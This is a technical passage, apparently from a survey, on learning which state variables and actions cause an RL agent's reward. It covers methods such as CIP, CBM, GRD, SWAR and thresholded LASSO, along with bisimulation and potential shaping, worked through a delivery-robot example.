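DirectLiNGAM uses each variable to predict the others and finds the one that is most nearly independent of the resulting prediction errors. It puts this variable first in the causal order, subtracts its effects from the others, and repeats the search on what remains. Once all the variables are ordered, it estimates the weights by ordinary least squares.

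The reward equation of Cao and colleagues has Gaussian noise, which contradicts DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. This is probably less serious than it looks, for two reasons. First, a theorem that Shimizu and colleagues use in their proof implies that a regression in the wrong causal direction can leave an error independent of the predictor only if every source of variation the two variables share is Gaussian. Gaussian noise in the reward therefore need not hide the direction, provided that the state variables are not Gaussian. Second, we already know that the reward comes after the state and the action, and DirectLiNGAM can accept such knowledge in advance. Once the order is known, only the least-squares step is left, and it works with Gaussian noise. Prior knowledge also reduces computing time. In simulations with 100 variables and 2,000 samples, information about half of the possible causal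 paths cut the median from about 20 hours to 7.5.

### A squared action

The assumption of linearity is a bigger problem. Let the reward be −a², with the action a spread evenly between −1 and 1. The least-squares weight is

weight = cov(a, r) / var(a) = −(E[a³] − E[a] × E[a²]) / var(a)

Both E[a³] and E[a] are zero because positive and negative actions balance, and the variance is 1/3, so the weight is zero. Yet the action determines the reward completely. Moving a away from zero lowers the reward equally in either direction, so the best straight line through the data is flat. A CMI test would detect the dependence, because a network can predict the reward exactly only if it receives the action as input.

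The weight also changes with the policy, even though the reward function stays the same. If the actions are spread between 0 and 1, the same formula gives a weight of −1, and if they are spread between −1 and 0, it gives +1.

Squared actions are common in this field's benchmarks, including the rewards of Ant, Reacher and the delivery robot. Reacher's distance term causes a similar problem, because a target 10 centimetres to the left of the fingertip lowers the reward as much as one 10 centimetres to the right. With evenly balanced data, a linear fit could give little or no weight to any of Reacher's reward parents. An engineer who knew about the squares could add a² to the list of variables, but would then be supplying part of the answer.

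CIP's procedure differs from its proof in another way. The proof holds all other states and actions fixed, but the first fit, as Cao and colleagues describe it, includes only states and rewards. If a policy drives the robot's motors harder when the battery is full, full batteries will coincide with larger motor penalties. A fit that omits the motor commands may then give the battery a weight even if the reward doesn't directly depend on it.

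Cao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on DirectLiNGAM is a limitation. They compared it with two other discovery algorithms, GES and PC, on three tasks, and it gave the best results with much less computation. But they measured how well the trained agents performed, not whether the arrows were correct, and they report no comparison of the reward weights with a known reward function. CIP uses the weights to augment its training data and guide exploration, which could well improve a policy even if some weights were wrong.

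### Switching off action dimensions

Actions are easier to test than state variables because the agent can set them directly. The delivery robot cannot change its floor colour without moving, but it could repeat a manoeuvre with one command altered and compare the results. In *Toward Causal-Aware RL*, Sun (2022) proposed State-Wise Action-Refined learning (SWAR), a method for finding redundant action dimensions by intervening on them.

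The published algorithms intervene inside learned models rather than in the environment. The agent acts, stores the step, and later multiplies the stored action by a mask. A selector network chooses the mask, which can differ from state to state. One prediction network receives the masked action and another receives the full action. If the masked prediction is nearly as good, training makes the selector more likely to choose that mask again. A penalty of λ for each dimension kept trains it to keep few dimensions. This is in effect CBM's comparison with and without a variable, except that a selector learns which variables to leave out.

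Neither version of SWAR looks for reward parents in the strict sense. TD-SWAR predicts the value of an action, which includes later rewards, so it would keep a steering command that doesn't affect the immediate reward but brings the robot closer to the door. Dyn-SWAR predicts the next state and doesn't use the reward. If the robot lost a point each time it sounded a horn, Dyn-SWAR would still discard the horn command because it doesn't change the recorded state. Sun acknowledges that a complete selector would combine the actions that affect the next state with those that affect the reward.

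Sun added 100 useless action dimensions to each of five control tasks, which originally had between one and six. Both versions of the method, TD-SWAR and Dyn-SWAR, learned faster than the standard algorithm they build on. Dyn-SWAR performed almost as well as an agent that had the useless dimensions removed by hand, while TD-SWAR did less well on the two walking robots. TD-SWAR's prediction target changes with the policy and the value estimates, but Dyn-SWAR's stays the same, so 10,000 to 25,000 steps of experience were enough to train Dyn-SWAR's selector.

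Sun knew which dimensions were useless and could easily have counted how many of them the selectors removed, but the paper gives such counts only for artificial classification data. On three datasets with 100 inputs, the selector found between 91% and 100% of the relevant inputs. Of the inputs it selected, 4% were irrelevant on one dataset, 5% on another and 43% on the third. The inputs were statistically independent of each other, so these tests had no variable like the robot's floor colour, which varies with a true parent.

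### Thresholded LASSO and its guarantee

Zhou (2024), in *Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses a less general method in order to obtain a guarantee. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. The method requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. These features can include squares, so the reward can depend on a squared action if that square is listed as a feature.

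The method begins with LASSO, a form of linear regression that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero but tends to leave small nonzero weights on some irrelevant features, so the method drops every feature whose weight is below a cutoff and refits the rest by ordinary least squares. It then estimates the value of actions using only the remaining features.

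Whether a feature survives depends on its signal strength. The theorem's basic unit is

u = σ × √(2 ln p / n)

where σ is the size of the noise, p is the number of features and n is the number of samples. For 50 standardized features, noise of 0.6 and 1,000 samples, u is about 0.05, and four times as much data would halve it. The theorem promises, with high probability, to keep every feature in a "strong" group, provided that the smallest weight in the group exceeds u by a sufficient factor. The factor grows with the number of relevant features and depends on how strongly the features overlap. No small group of features may be so closely related that the data cannot separate their effects.

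The theorem also limits how many features the method keeps. The limit is twice a total in which each weight above u counts as one and each smaller weight counts as its square divided by u². For example, three weights above u and four at half of u give a total of 3 + 4 × 0.25 = 4, so the method keeps at most eight features. It may miss all four features with the smaller weights, since the guarantee does not cover them.

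Zhou also assumes that variables the reward doesn't depend on have no effect on the future values of those it does. The ripples a boat makes satisfy this assumption because they don't steer the boat. The delivery robot violates it because its speed is absent from the reward but changes the distance at the next step. The method is for problems where every state variable that affects the reward does so directly.

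Zhou's method has the clearest check against a known answer of the methods in this section. In a simulation with 50 state variables, 10 of them relevant, Zhou measured the shares of relevant and irrelevant variables that the method kept, averaged over 50 runs. Zhou compared the method with thresholded LASSO applied to the estimated values instead of the rewards. The two found relevant variables about equally well, but the value-based version also kept many irrelevant ones. Zhou explains that an early mistake in the value estimate can spread through the dynamics and later look like a real signal. This fits Sun's difficulties in selecting actions by value. The simulation favoured the method, since the reward was linear and the dynamics had the structure the method requires.

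### Thresholds as sparsity settings

| Method | What it tests | Effects it can detect | Setting that controls sparsity | Check of reward edges against a known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | state variables | any that its network can learn | threshold ε on the CMI | diagrams of the reward's ancestors in one task |
| CIP | state variables and actions | linear | threshold θ on state weights | none |
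| SWAR | actions | any that its networks can learn, state by state | penalty λ per action dimension | none in control tasks |
| Zhou's method | features of state and action | linear in the listed features | LASSO penalty and a cutoff | rates of correct and false selections in a simulation |

All the reward tests need a reward for each step. Running them on the step rewards that GRD predicts would be circular, because GRD computes those rewards from the variables in its own mask, so a test could only find those variables again.

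Wang and colleagues (2022) say that CDL has an advantage over penalised masks because it has no regularization parameter. But they write in their appendix that the threshold ε is important and determines the accuracy of the graph, and they used 0.02 in some environments and 0.01 in others. Zhou makes the related point that screening methods of this kind rely on unstated assumptions about signal strength. One practical advantage of a threshold over a penalty is that, after computing the CMI of every variable, an engineer can try several thresholds without retraining the network and see which variables were close to the cutoff.

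Changing a variable's units can also change whether its linear weight passes a threshold, but not whether its CMI does. Switching from metres to millimetres leaves the CMI the same but turns a weight of −1 per metre into −0.001 per millimetre. A fixed θ could therefore keep the robot's distance in metres and drop it in millimetres. Zhou's algorithm avoids this by first rescaling every feature to the same variance. After rescaling, though, a variable that barely moved during data collection gets a small weight, however much the reward would change if it moved further.

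## How the policy uses the learned graph

GRD, CBM and CIP all learn which variables affect the reward. GRD and CBM use the result to remove variables from the policy's input, while CIP leaves that input unchanged and uses the graph to make extra training data and guide exploration.

### Why the policy needs more than the parents

Suppose the delivery robot's policy received only distance, the one state variable that is a reward parent. It would have to send the same commands to two robots one metre from the door, even if one was rolling at a metre per step and would arrive whatever its motors did, while the other was stationary and had to start its motors. Adding speed would let the policy distinguish these two robots, but it still couldn't tell when a robot has a weak battery and needs stronger motor commands to pick up the same speed. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang,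 Lyle and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of CartPole, a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities.

A variable can matter even if no action can change it. CDL, the predecessor of CBM, keeps the variables that actions can change, plus any that affect how actions change them. Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that a self-driving car trained this way would ignore traffic lights, because it has no effect on them. Tracing arrows back from the reward avoids this omission. If the car loses points for crossing on red, the light's colour is a reward parent. A countdown timer on the light would be an ancestor, since it affects the colour a few seconds later. The car could use the timer to decide whether to slow down.

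Huang and colleagues' recursive rule collects every state variable with an arrow to the reward or to a variable already collected. They call the resulting set the *action-sufficient state representation* and prove that, under the Markov condition and faithfulness, it is the smallest set of state variables sufficient for learning a policy. They also give an equivalent test, which includes a variable if and only if it still carries information about the discounted sum of all later rewards, given the last two actions and the set's previous values. An engineer could in principle run this test directly, but Zhou's simulation suggested that selecting variables by long-run value lets in irrelevant ones. This is a reason to learn the reward's parents and the state-to-state arrows separately and then trace the arrows back, as GRD and CBM do.

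The set is the smallest one sufficient for predicting returns, but a policy can sometimes act optimally with fewer variables. Suppose the robot also lost a point per step for every degree of outdoor temperature, and temperature affected nothing else. Temperature would belong to the set because later rewards would depend on it, but the best commands would be the same on hot and cold days.

### The bisimulation theorem

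Zhang and colleagues (2020) connect reward ancestors to *bisimulation*, an older definition of when two states are interchangeable. States s₁ and s₂ are bisimilar if, for every action a,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a) for every group G of bisimilar states

Here R is the expected reward and P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state falls in group G. For a robot that washes dishes, two kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper are bisimilar. Two states of the delivery robot that differ only in whether the vase is intact are also bisimilar. Two states that differ in battery charge are not bisimilar. They earn the same reward now, but charge affects the robot's speed, which affects the distance it travels and therefore its later rewards.

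The theorem is that if a system drops every variable except the reward's ancestors, it merges only bisimilar states. This holds because any variable with an arrow into the set of ancestors is already in the set. The ancestors' next values and the reward therefore depend only on the ancestors' present values and the action.

The theorem covers a family of environments and has three assumptions:

- Each observation corresponds to exactly one underlying state.
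- Given the present observation, the variables in the next observation are independent of each other, so nothing affects anything else within a step.
- Each environment in the family results from an intervention on a single variable.

Wang and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to CBM. They assume full observation, which satisfies the first condition, and they don't need the third because they work with one environment at a time. They acknowledge that the second fails for some variables, because their simulator describes an object's rotation by four numbers that cannot vary independently. They report that CBM still learned accurate dynamics.

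The theorem guarantees that the ancestors are enough, but something simpler might also be enough. For example, if a camera recorded the exact shade of the traffic light, a bisimulation could merge all the shades of red, while a mask could only keep or drop the shade entirely.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) find the reward's ancestors by searching for its parents, then for the parents of those variables, and so on until no new ones appear. They tried this on a toy system in which x₁ and x₂ each carried over from their own previous value, and x₃ was a noisy copy of the previous x₂. The search kept x₁ and x₂. When they forced x₃ to new values, a linear predictor given only x₁ and x₂ had no generalization error, while one given all three variables made large errors.

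### GRD's compact representation

GRD multiplies the state by a mask before passing it to the policy, and Zhang and colleagues (2023) call the result the *compact representation*. In words, they define it almost exactly as Huang and colleagues define their set, including the recursion. Their formula for the mask is different. With ∨ for entry-by-entry "or", it amounts to

policy mask = Mₛ ∨ (variables with an arrow to the first reward parent) ∨ … ∨ (variables with an arrow to the last reward parent)

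This formula goes back only one step from the reward parents. For the delivery robot, Mₛ is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the only reward parent, distance, has arrows from distance and speed. The formula therefore gives (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The recursive definition gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) because it also includes the battery, which affects distance only through speed.

The conference slides by Zhang and colleagues also give the one-step rule, which includes a variable in the mask if it affects the current reward or the next one. A programmer could repeat the step until the mask stopped growing, but neither the formula nor the slides include such a loop.

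If GRD stops after one step, it drops every variable that takes longer to affect the reward. Both the actor and the critic in soft actor-critic receive the masked state. If battery charge were masked out, the critic would have to assign the same value to a robot with a full battery and one with a flat battery, and the actor would have to drive them in the same way. The loss is probably small on the simulated robots in GRD's tests, because connected joints push on one another within a single step. It would be larger in a task with a chain of preconditions, such as fetching a key to open a door on the way to a goal.

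Both versions of the mask hide the vase from the policy. If the designer later added a penalty for breaking the vase, the policy could not learn to steer around it until GRD had learned the new arrow and added the vase to the policy's input.

Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that GRD earned more reward on all eight tasks when its policy received only the compact representation than when it received the whole state. They explain that only the variables tied to the predicted rewards "reflect the agents' goals", so the policy's input matches the signal that trains it. If the learned graph omits a variable that the true reward depends on, the predicted rewards don't account for it, and the policy may not receive it either.

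The smaller input plausibly explains GRD's lead on most of the tasks, but it doesn't explain Swimmer well. In the Swimmer graph the paper shows, every state variable has an arrow to the reward, so the mask would remove nothing and the two versions would be the same. GRD's lead on Swimmer must come from earlier in training, from runs with different graphs, or from chance.

A separate test on Ant shows the mask's effect more directly. While evaluating trained policies, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 to the 84 unused state dimensions. GRD's performance did not change, while all three baselines performed worse. This result is guaranteed once the mask has zeros for those dimensions, because the noise never reaches the policy. The test therefore confirms that GRD found the right zeros on Ant, but it provides little evidence of robustness to changes in the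 variables GRD keeps.

*A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a later multi-agent system that learns a state-to-reward mask for each agent. The system's equations have no state-to-state arrows, so they identify the reward's parents but not its other ancestors.

### CBM against an oracle

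In CBM's experiments, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the irrelevant variables harder to ignore by adding 20 distractors that took random values between −1 and 1, besides the 20 that mix the robot's action commands. No distractor affected any other variable. They compared CBM with an "oracle" that received exactly the variables each task needs, a policy that received every variable, and three other ways of choosing variables, including CDL. They ran each method with five seeds on five tasks.

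The oracle, which had the correct mask, learned fastest on every task. CBM was among the closest to it on every task and nearly matched it on Pick, Cheetah and Walker. Masking helped most on hard tasks. In Series, a robot arm has to use an L-shaped tool to pull a block within reach, then pick up the block and put it in a container. The policy that received every variable learned only to grasp the tool in 40,000 episodes, while CBM made much faster progress. On Walker, an easy task, every method did well except Denoised MDP, which had masked out some of the robot's joint angles and velocities and did worse than the policy that received every variable.

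Tracing arrows back can magnify small errors in the graph. Wang and colleagues compared an explicit model of how the state changes, which predicts each variable's next value, with an implicit one, which scores many candidate values and picks the best.

| Share correct | Explicit model | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows between variables, block environment | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Variables kept or dropped, Pick | 53.2% | 95.7% |
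| Variables kept or dropped, Stack | 59.6% | 95.7% |

A difference of 3 percentage points in the arrows led to a difference of about 40 points in the variables. One false arrow into the set of ancestors adds a variable that doesn't belong, along with everything that affects it. A one-step rule like GRD's formula would limit this kind of error but would miss distant ancestors.

Wang and colleagues also tested trained policies on Pick and Stack after replacing every variable the task doesn't need with random noise. Only the oracle and CBM kept roughly the same success rate. CDL's success rate fell because its policy still received the states of the other movable blocks and the distractors that depend on the action. This is stronger evidence than GRD's noise test, because the replaced variables had changed during training and some of them changed with the robot's actions.

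If a mask changes while the policy is learning, CBM resets the policy and retrains it on stored experience, since a network trained on one set of inputs may do badly on another.

### Making new data by swapping variables

In CIP, Cao and colleagues use the graph to recombine stored transitions. They take two transitions and swap the present and next values of the state variables that the graph marks as irrelevant to the reward, leaving each action and reward unchanged. The delivery robot's data might give the following result.

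| | Transition A | Transition B | A after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 2 |
| Speed | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Battery | 80% → 79% | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% |
| Vase | intact | broken | broken |
| Floor | grey | blue | blue |
| Commands | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Reward | −3.2 | 0 | −3.2 |

In the real data, blue floors went with high rewards because the blue tiles are near the door. The new transition pairs a blue floor with a low reward, and enough examples like it would remove the misleading pattern without any more driving.

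But the new transition is also physically impossible, since the robot moves a metre at zero speed. CIP swaps variables that have no direct arrow to the reward, so it treats speed and battery as irrelevant. The reward in the new record is still correct, so a model of the immediate reward could safely learn from it, but a model of how the state changes, or of long-run value, would learn something false. Swapping only variables that are not ancestors of the reward would avoid this, because the ancestors would keep their recorded values.

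A more serious problem arises if the graph misses a reward parent. Suppose the robot recorded distance in millimetres and the weight for distance fell below CIP's threshold. CIP would then swap distance too, and could produce a record of a robot standing at the door with a reward of −3.2. The new data keep the old reward while the distance changes, so any model trained on them would learn that distance doesn't matter.

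The error can reinforce itself because, in the algorithm as printed, CIP adds the swapped transitions to the buffer it later samples to refit the graph. If half of a sample had randomly swapped distances, the fitted weight for distance would fall to about half its true value, making distance even less likely to pass the threshold next time. The policy's updates use a separate buffer of real experience, which should limit the damage, but the error could still affect the policy through the action weights that CIP fits to the swapped data.

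Cao and colleagues also tried masking the irrelevant variables instead of swapping them. Both versions reached a 100% success rate on four robot-arm tasks, but swapping reached it sooner. Swapping also did better on tasks with rare rewards and on walking and running tasks. This isn't quite a fair test of masking because the mask, as they describe it, removes every variable without a direct arrow to the reward, so it would hide the delivery robot's speed and battery from the policy. A mask that kept all the reward's ancestors might have done better.

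### Weighting actions in exploration

CIP's other use of the graph concerns *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next. It is the mutual information between the action and the next state,

empowerment = H(a | s) − H(a | s, s′)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and s′ is the next state. Suppose a robot picks one of four commands at random, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. If each command leads to a different next state, an observer who sees that state can tell which command the robot chose, so the second term is 0 and empowerment is 2 bits. If something blocks the wheels and the commands all lead to the same state, the second term is also 2 bits and empowerment is 0.

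CIP multiplies each action dimension's contribution to both terms by that dimension's weight in the reward graph. It then multiplies the result by 0.2 and adds it to the value that the policy maximises, replacing soft actor-critic's usual bonus for random actions. The policy should therefore explore most along the dimensions that affect the reward.

However, the weights measure only effects on the immediate reward. The delivery robot's commands affect that reward only through the penalty for motor effort. Their benefit arrives two steps later, after they have changed the speed and the speed has changed the distance. Even a perfectly accurate weight would therefore reflect a command's effort penalty but not its benefit. In benchmarks such as HalfCheetah, the reward depends on movement during the step itself, so the weights can also capture some of the benefit.

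Cao and colleagues ran each method with four seeds. The table gives average returns for CIP, for CIP with one component removed, and for two baselines: soft actor-critic (SAC) and BAC, which makes more use of past successes.

| Task | CIP | Without swapping | Without empowerment | SAC | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12,594 | 12,225 | 10,986 | 10,888 | 10,276 |
| Ant | 6,418 | 6,231 | 6,295 | 6,062 | 6,511 |
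| Walker2d | 5,624 | 5,294 | 5,547 | 5,251 | 3,316 |
| Hopper | 2,846 | 2,308 | 2,270 | 2,266 | 2,263 |
| Hopper Stand | 936 | 931 | 785 | 936 | 932 |

On HalfCheetah, most of CIP's lead over SAC disappears without empowerment, while swapping contributes much less. On Walker2d, swapping matters more. Hopper's results are too variable to conclude much from, since CIP's standard deviation of 882 exceeds its 580-point lead over SAC. CIP's clearest success is a task in which a robot hand with up to 28 controllable joints opens a door. After 700,000 steps, CIP succeeded almost every time, while the three baselines made little progress. CIP without empowerment also failed to learn the task.

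These comparisons suggest that empowerment helps exploration, but they don't isolate the causal graph's contribution. Removing empowerment removes the whole exploration bonus, including the weights. A version with equal weights for all action dimensions would show whether knowing the reward's parents helped.

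## What the data can and cannot settle about the reward

GRD's policy gets both its rewards and its inputs from the learned graph, so it matters whether enough data always leads to the right graph. Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that it does if the Markov condition and faithfulness hold and there are no hidden confounders. Under these assumptions, they argue, the masks, the reward function g, the state dynamics f and the unseen step rewards are all *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data on states, actions and total returns would determine them uniquely.

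### The proof

The proof adds two assumptions. Noise is additive, and the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed set of basis functions, which are functions of the state and action chosen in advance:

r = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + ε

For the delivery robot, φ₁ could be the distance and φ₂ the sum of the squared commands, with true weights of −1 and −0.1. Adding up the steps of an episode, and leaving out the discount, gives

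R = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + total noise

Here z₁ is the sum of φ₁ over the episode, z₂ is the sum of φ₂, and so on. The step rewards have dropped out, and what remains is a regression of returns on episode totals. Zhang and colleagues solve it by *ridge regression*, which picks the weights that minimise

½ Σ (R − w·z)² + ½ λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over episodes. The last term discourages large weights, and its λ has nothing to do with GRD's sparsity penalties. Setting the derivative to zero gives

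w = (ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹ZR

where Z has one column of totals for each episode, R now stands for the list of returns, and I is the identity matrix. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the data identify the weights, and with them the reward function and its masks. They treat the next value of each state variable in the same way. Finally, they use the Markov condition and faithfulness to argue that two variables lack an edge exactly when some set of other variables makes them independent. The order in time gives each edge its direction.

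### Ridge regression always gives an answer

The ridge regression formula gives exactly one set of weights even when the data fit many. Many pairs of weights fit the robot's four-step episode, in which both totals are 6 and the return is −6.6. With a small λ, ridge regression gives about −0.55 for both weights, the pair with the smallest sum of squares. Recording the same episode a million times would not change the answer. Adding the episode with totals of 10 and 6 and a return of −10.6 moves the weights almost exactly to −1 and −0.1.

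The second episode helped because its totals were not in the same proportion as those of the first. In general, the data identify the weights only if the matrix ZZᵀ is invertible without the added λI, which means that no combination of basis functions has a total of zero in every episode. The proof omits this condition. Adding λI hides any failure of the condition because it makes the matrix invertible whatever the data are.

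Ridge regression hardly ever gives a weight of exactly zero, so turning the weights into masks requires someone to decide which ones count as edges. Independence tests could do this, but they need the reward at each step, which nobody has recorded. They would have to use the rewards that the regression predicts, so any errors in those predictions would affect the tests. The regression also recovers only the average reward for each state and action. If the rewards are noisy, the total doesn't show how much of the noise came from each step. This is fairly harmless, since most training methods maximise an average.

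In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) use nearly the same regression but draw weaker conclusions from it. They give each state-action pair its own unknown reward and count how often each episode visits each pair. Their bound on the error of the estimated rewards uses a norm that depends on the data. The bound is tight for combinations of rewards measured in many episodes, but it does not shrink for those measured in none.

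Suppose every episode passes through the starting state once and the door once, with one possible action in each. Moving a point of reward from the start to the door leaves every episode's total reward unchanged. Where the point belongs therefore cannot be determined from the totals, however many episodes are observed, but it doesn't affect any policy's return. This is why Efroni and colleagues can guarantee good behaviour even though some individual rewards may remain unknown. With known dynamics, their algorithm's total regret over K episodes grows roughly as √K, so the average regret per episode goes to zero.

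### Potential shaping

Moving a point from the start to the door is a simple case of *potential shaping*. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, and the shaped reward for a step from s to s′ is

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose an episode with γ = 1 has rewards of 1, 0 and 2 and passes through four states with potentials 0, 3, 1 and 0.

| Step | Original reward | Potential before | Potential after | Shaped reward |
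|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | | | 3 |

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last could affect the total, and both are zero. The two sets of rewards look quite different, but an agent that receives only the total of 3 cannot tell them apart.

Engineers normally use shaping to guide an agent towards a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other change to the reward has this guarantee without further assumptions about the environment, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on this result, describes a simulated bicycle that earned a bonus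 for riding towards its goal and lost nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Potential-based shaping would have subtracted the bonus each time the bicycle rode back.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what total returns determine. Given the return of every possible episode, the reward function is unique except for two kinds of change:

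- potential shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state
- any change at all to the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach from a starting state

Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a fully observed state, episodes that never end and a discount γ strictly between 0 and 1. An episode that stops counts as one that stays in a terminal state, where the reward and the potential are zero. The discount shrinks the last potential to zero, but GRD's experiments use γ = 1, so the potential at the end of an episode counts in full. For this case, Klassen's slides add the conditions that every policy must eventually reach an end state it cannot leave and that the potential there must be zero. The example in the table satisfies both conditions.

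### When a shaped reward needs only the state and action

The theorem allows rewards that depend on the next state, but GRD's reward model receives only the current state and action. This rules out many shaped rewards, because shaping uses Φ(s′), the potential of the next state. Shaping a state-action reward produces another state-action reward only if, for each state and action, all possible next states have the same potential. As Skalse and colleagues point out, this always holds in a deterministic environment, because the state and action determine the next state.

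The delivery robot is such a case, because its next distance is its distance minus its speed. Suppose every training episode starts 3 metres from the door and ends at the door, and let the potentials at 3, 2, 1 and 0 metres be 0, 3, 1 and 0 again. For a robot that moves one metre per step, shaping changes the rewards from −3.2, −2.2, −1.2 and 0 to −0.2, −4.2, −2.2 and 0. At 2 metres, shaping adds nothing to the reward if the robot stands still, but adds −2 if it moves at a metre per step. The shaped reward therefore depends directly on speed, which was only an ancestor of the original reward. Because the total is still −6.6, returns from these episodes cannot settle whether speed is a reward parent.

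This does not quite refute the proposition, because GRD's equations add noise to every state variable. If the noise is Gaussian, any state can follow any other, so the potential has to be the same everywhere and shaping disappears. A deterministic environment also violates faithfulness, because once the robot's distance and speed are known, the next distance gives no further information, even though it has its own arrow to the next reward. The proposition's assumptions therefore exclude the deterministic case. However, Zhang and colleagues tested GRD in MuJoCo, and physics simulators of this kind normally calculate the next state without noise.

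The fixed basis functions can also rule out shaping. If the only basis functions are distance and squared commands, no weighting of them can express a term that depends on speed. Skalse and colleagues mention that limiting rewards to given features may reduce the ambiguity in this way. But when GRD runs, it uses a neural network rather than a fixed list of features, and the network could easily represent the shaped reward.

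The range of starting and stopping points also matters. If the delivery robot started some episodes at 2 metres and 1 metre too, the potentials there would also have to be zero, which would remove the ambiguity. GRD's simulated robots stop after at most 1,000 steps, wherever they are, so a fixed potential would usually change the total reward, but only slightly. In Ant, where GRD's return was about 6,500, a potential that ranges over 3 points can change the reward for a single step by up to 3, but it can't change the total by more than 3 either, which is about 0.05% of the return. The plots of predicted and true rewards for Ant suggest that GRD avoided large errors of this kind there, perhaps because networks tend to find simple functions first.

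The ambiguity would return if the state variables included a clock. The course notes *Reward Shaping* describe a version of shaping for fixed-length episodes in which each time step has its own potential. Only the potentials at the first and last steps then need to be zero, wherever the robot stops.

CIP avoids the problem because it receives a reward at every step. Cao and colleagues state that their reward masks are identifiable under the Markov condition and faithfulness. Potential shaping doesn't undermine that claim, because observing each reward distinguishes a first reward of 4 from a first reward of 1. The difficulties with duplicates, missing data and hidden causes, described below, apply equally to CIP and GRD.

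### The same policy from a different graph

Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged because it shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount. If Q(s, a) is the best return available after taking action a in state s, then the shaped version is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The proof in Klassen's slides subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q, which leaves the same equation for the shaped reward. For the delivery robot at 2 metres, every way of finishing the job loses 3 points, so the best way doesn't change. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

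Skalse and colleagues propose judging ambiguity in the reward by what the reward will be used for. The ambiguity does no harm if every candidate reward leads to the same result. By this standard, returns are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment that produced them, but not to identify the reward's parents in the graph, because two rewards with the same optimal policy can have different parents.

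Klassen notes that setting the potential Φ to the optimal value of each state would make learning easy, because the best future return from every state would then be zero and the agent could take the action with the highest immediate reward. But the robot's optimal value depends on its battery, because a weak battery slows delivery. With this potential, the battery could therefore become a reward parent, and someone who read the graph as a list of what the designer cared about might wrongly include the battery.

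### New dynamics

A shaped reward can also become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose the building's owner polishes the first metre of the corridor. A robot 3 metres from the door now slips in place at its usual wheel speed of 1, and moves only if it sets both motor commands to 2. The shaped reward model still adds 3 points for a speed of 1 at 3 metres, because in training that speed always took the robot to 2 metres. Over ten steps, the robot's two options earn the following returns.

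| Plan | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spin the wheels for ten steps | −32 | −2 |
| Use full power once, then deliver | −7.2 | −7.2 |

Both rewards fitted the training returns perfectly, but delivering the parcel scores higher under the original reward and spinning the wheels scores higher under the shaped one. This happens because the shaped reward's bonus is computed from a next position predicted using the old dynamics. If it had been computed from the robot's actual next position, the bonus would have vanished when the robot slipped.

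Skalse and colleagues prove more broadly that, for many kinds of data, the learned reward in the new environment could be almost anything wherever the dynamics differ. The theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state, so it does not apply to GRD's reward model. The polished-floor example shows that a smaller problem remains.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest choosing the policy whose worst-case loss is smallest over the *feasible set*, the set of all rewards that fit the data. They observe that most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one. If the two rewards in the table were the only candidates and the two plans the only options, spinning could lose up to 24.8 points against the better plan, and delivering up to 5.2, so the robot should deliver. The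 5.2 also measures how badly the data fall short for this purpose. The method can be hard to apply when the feasible set is complicated, and Lazzati and Metelli give an efficient algorithm only for comparing two policies.

### Variables that move together

The remaining problems don't depend on whether rewards arrive at every step or only as a total. Suppose the delivery robot measures its distance from the door both with a laser and by counting wheel turns, and the two readings agree throughout training. The reward formula uses the laser reading. Methods differ in how they handle these duplicate readings.

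Each reading adds no information once the other is known, so both have a CMI of zero and CBM's test drops both, although the reward depends on distance more than on anything else. Training a mask under a sparsity penalty favours keeping one reading, since dropping both would ruin the predictions, but the data give no basis for choosing the laser. The choice may depend on the random numbers at the start of training. GRD could keep both, because its penalty has little effect on edges that are already close to certain.

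Linear methods such as ridge regression spread the weight across both readings. Ridge regression gives each reading −0.5 instead of giving the laser −1, so a cutoff of 0.6 on the size of the weights would remove both. The even split depends on the units. If the wheel counter reports centimetres, its numbers are a hundred times larger, so a weight of about −0.01 on the counter accounts for nearly all of the predicted reward, and the laser's weight falls to about −0.0001. When the units match, LASSO's penalty is the same for every split.

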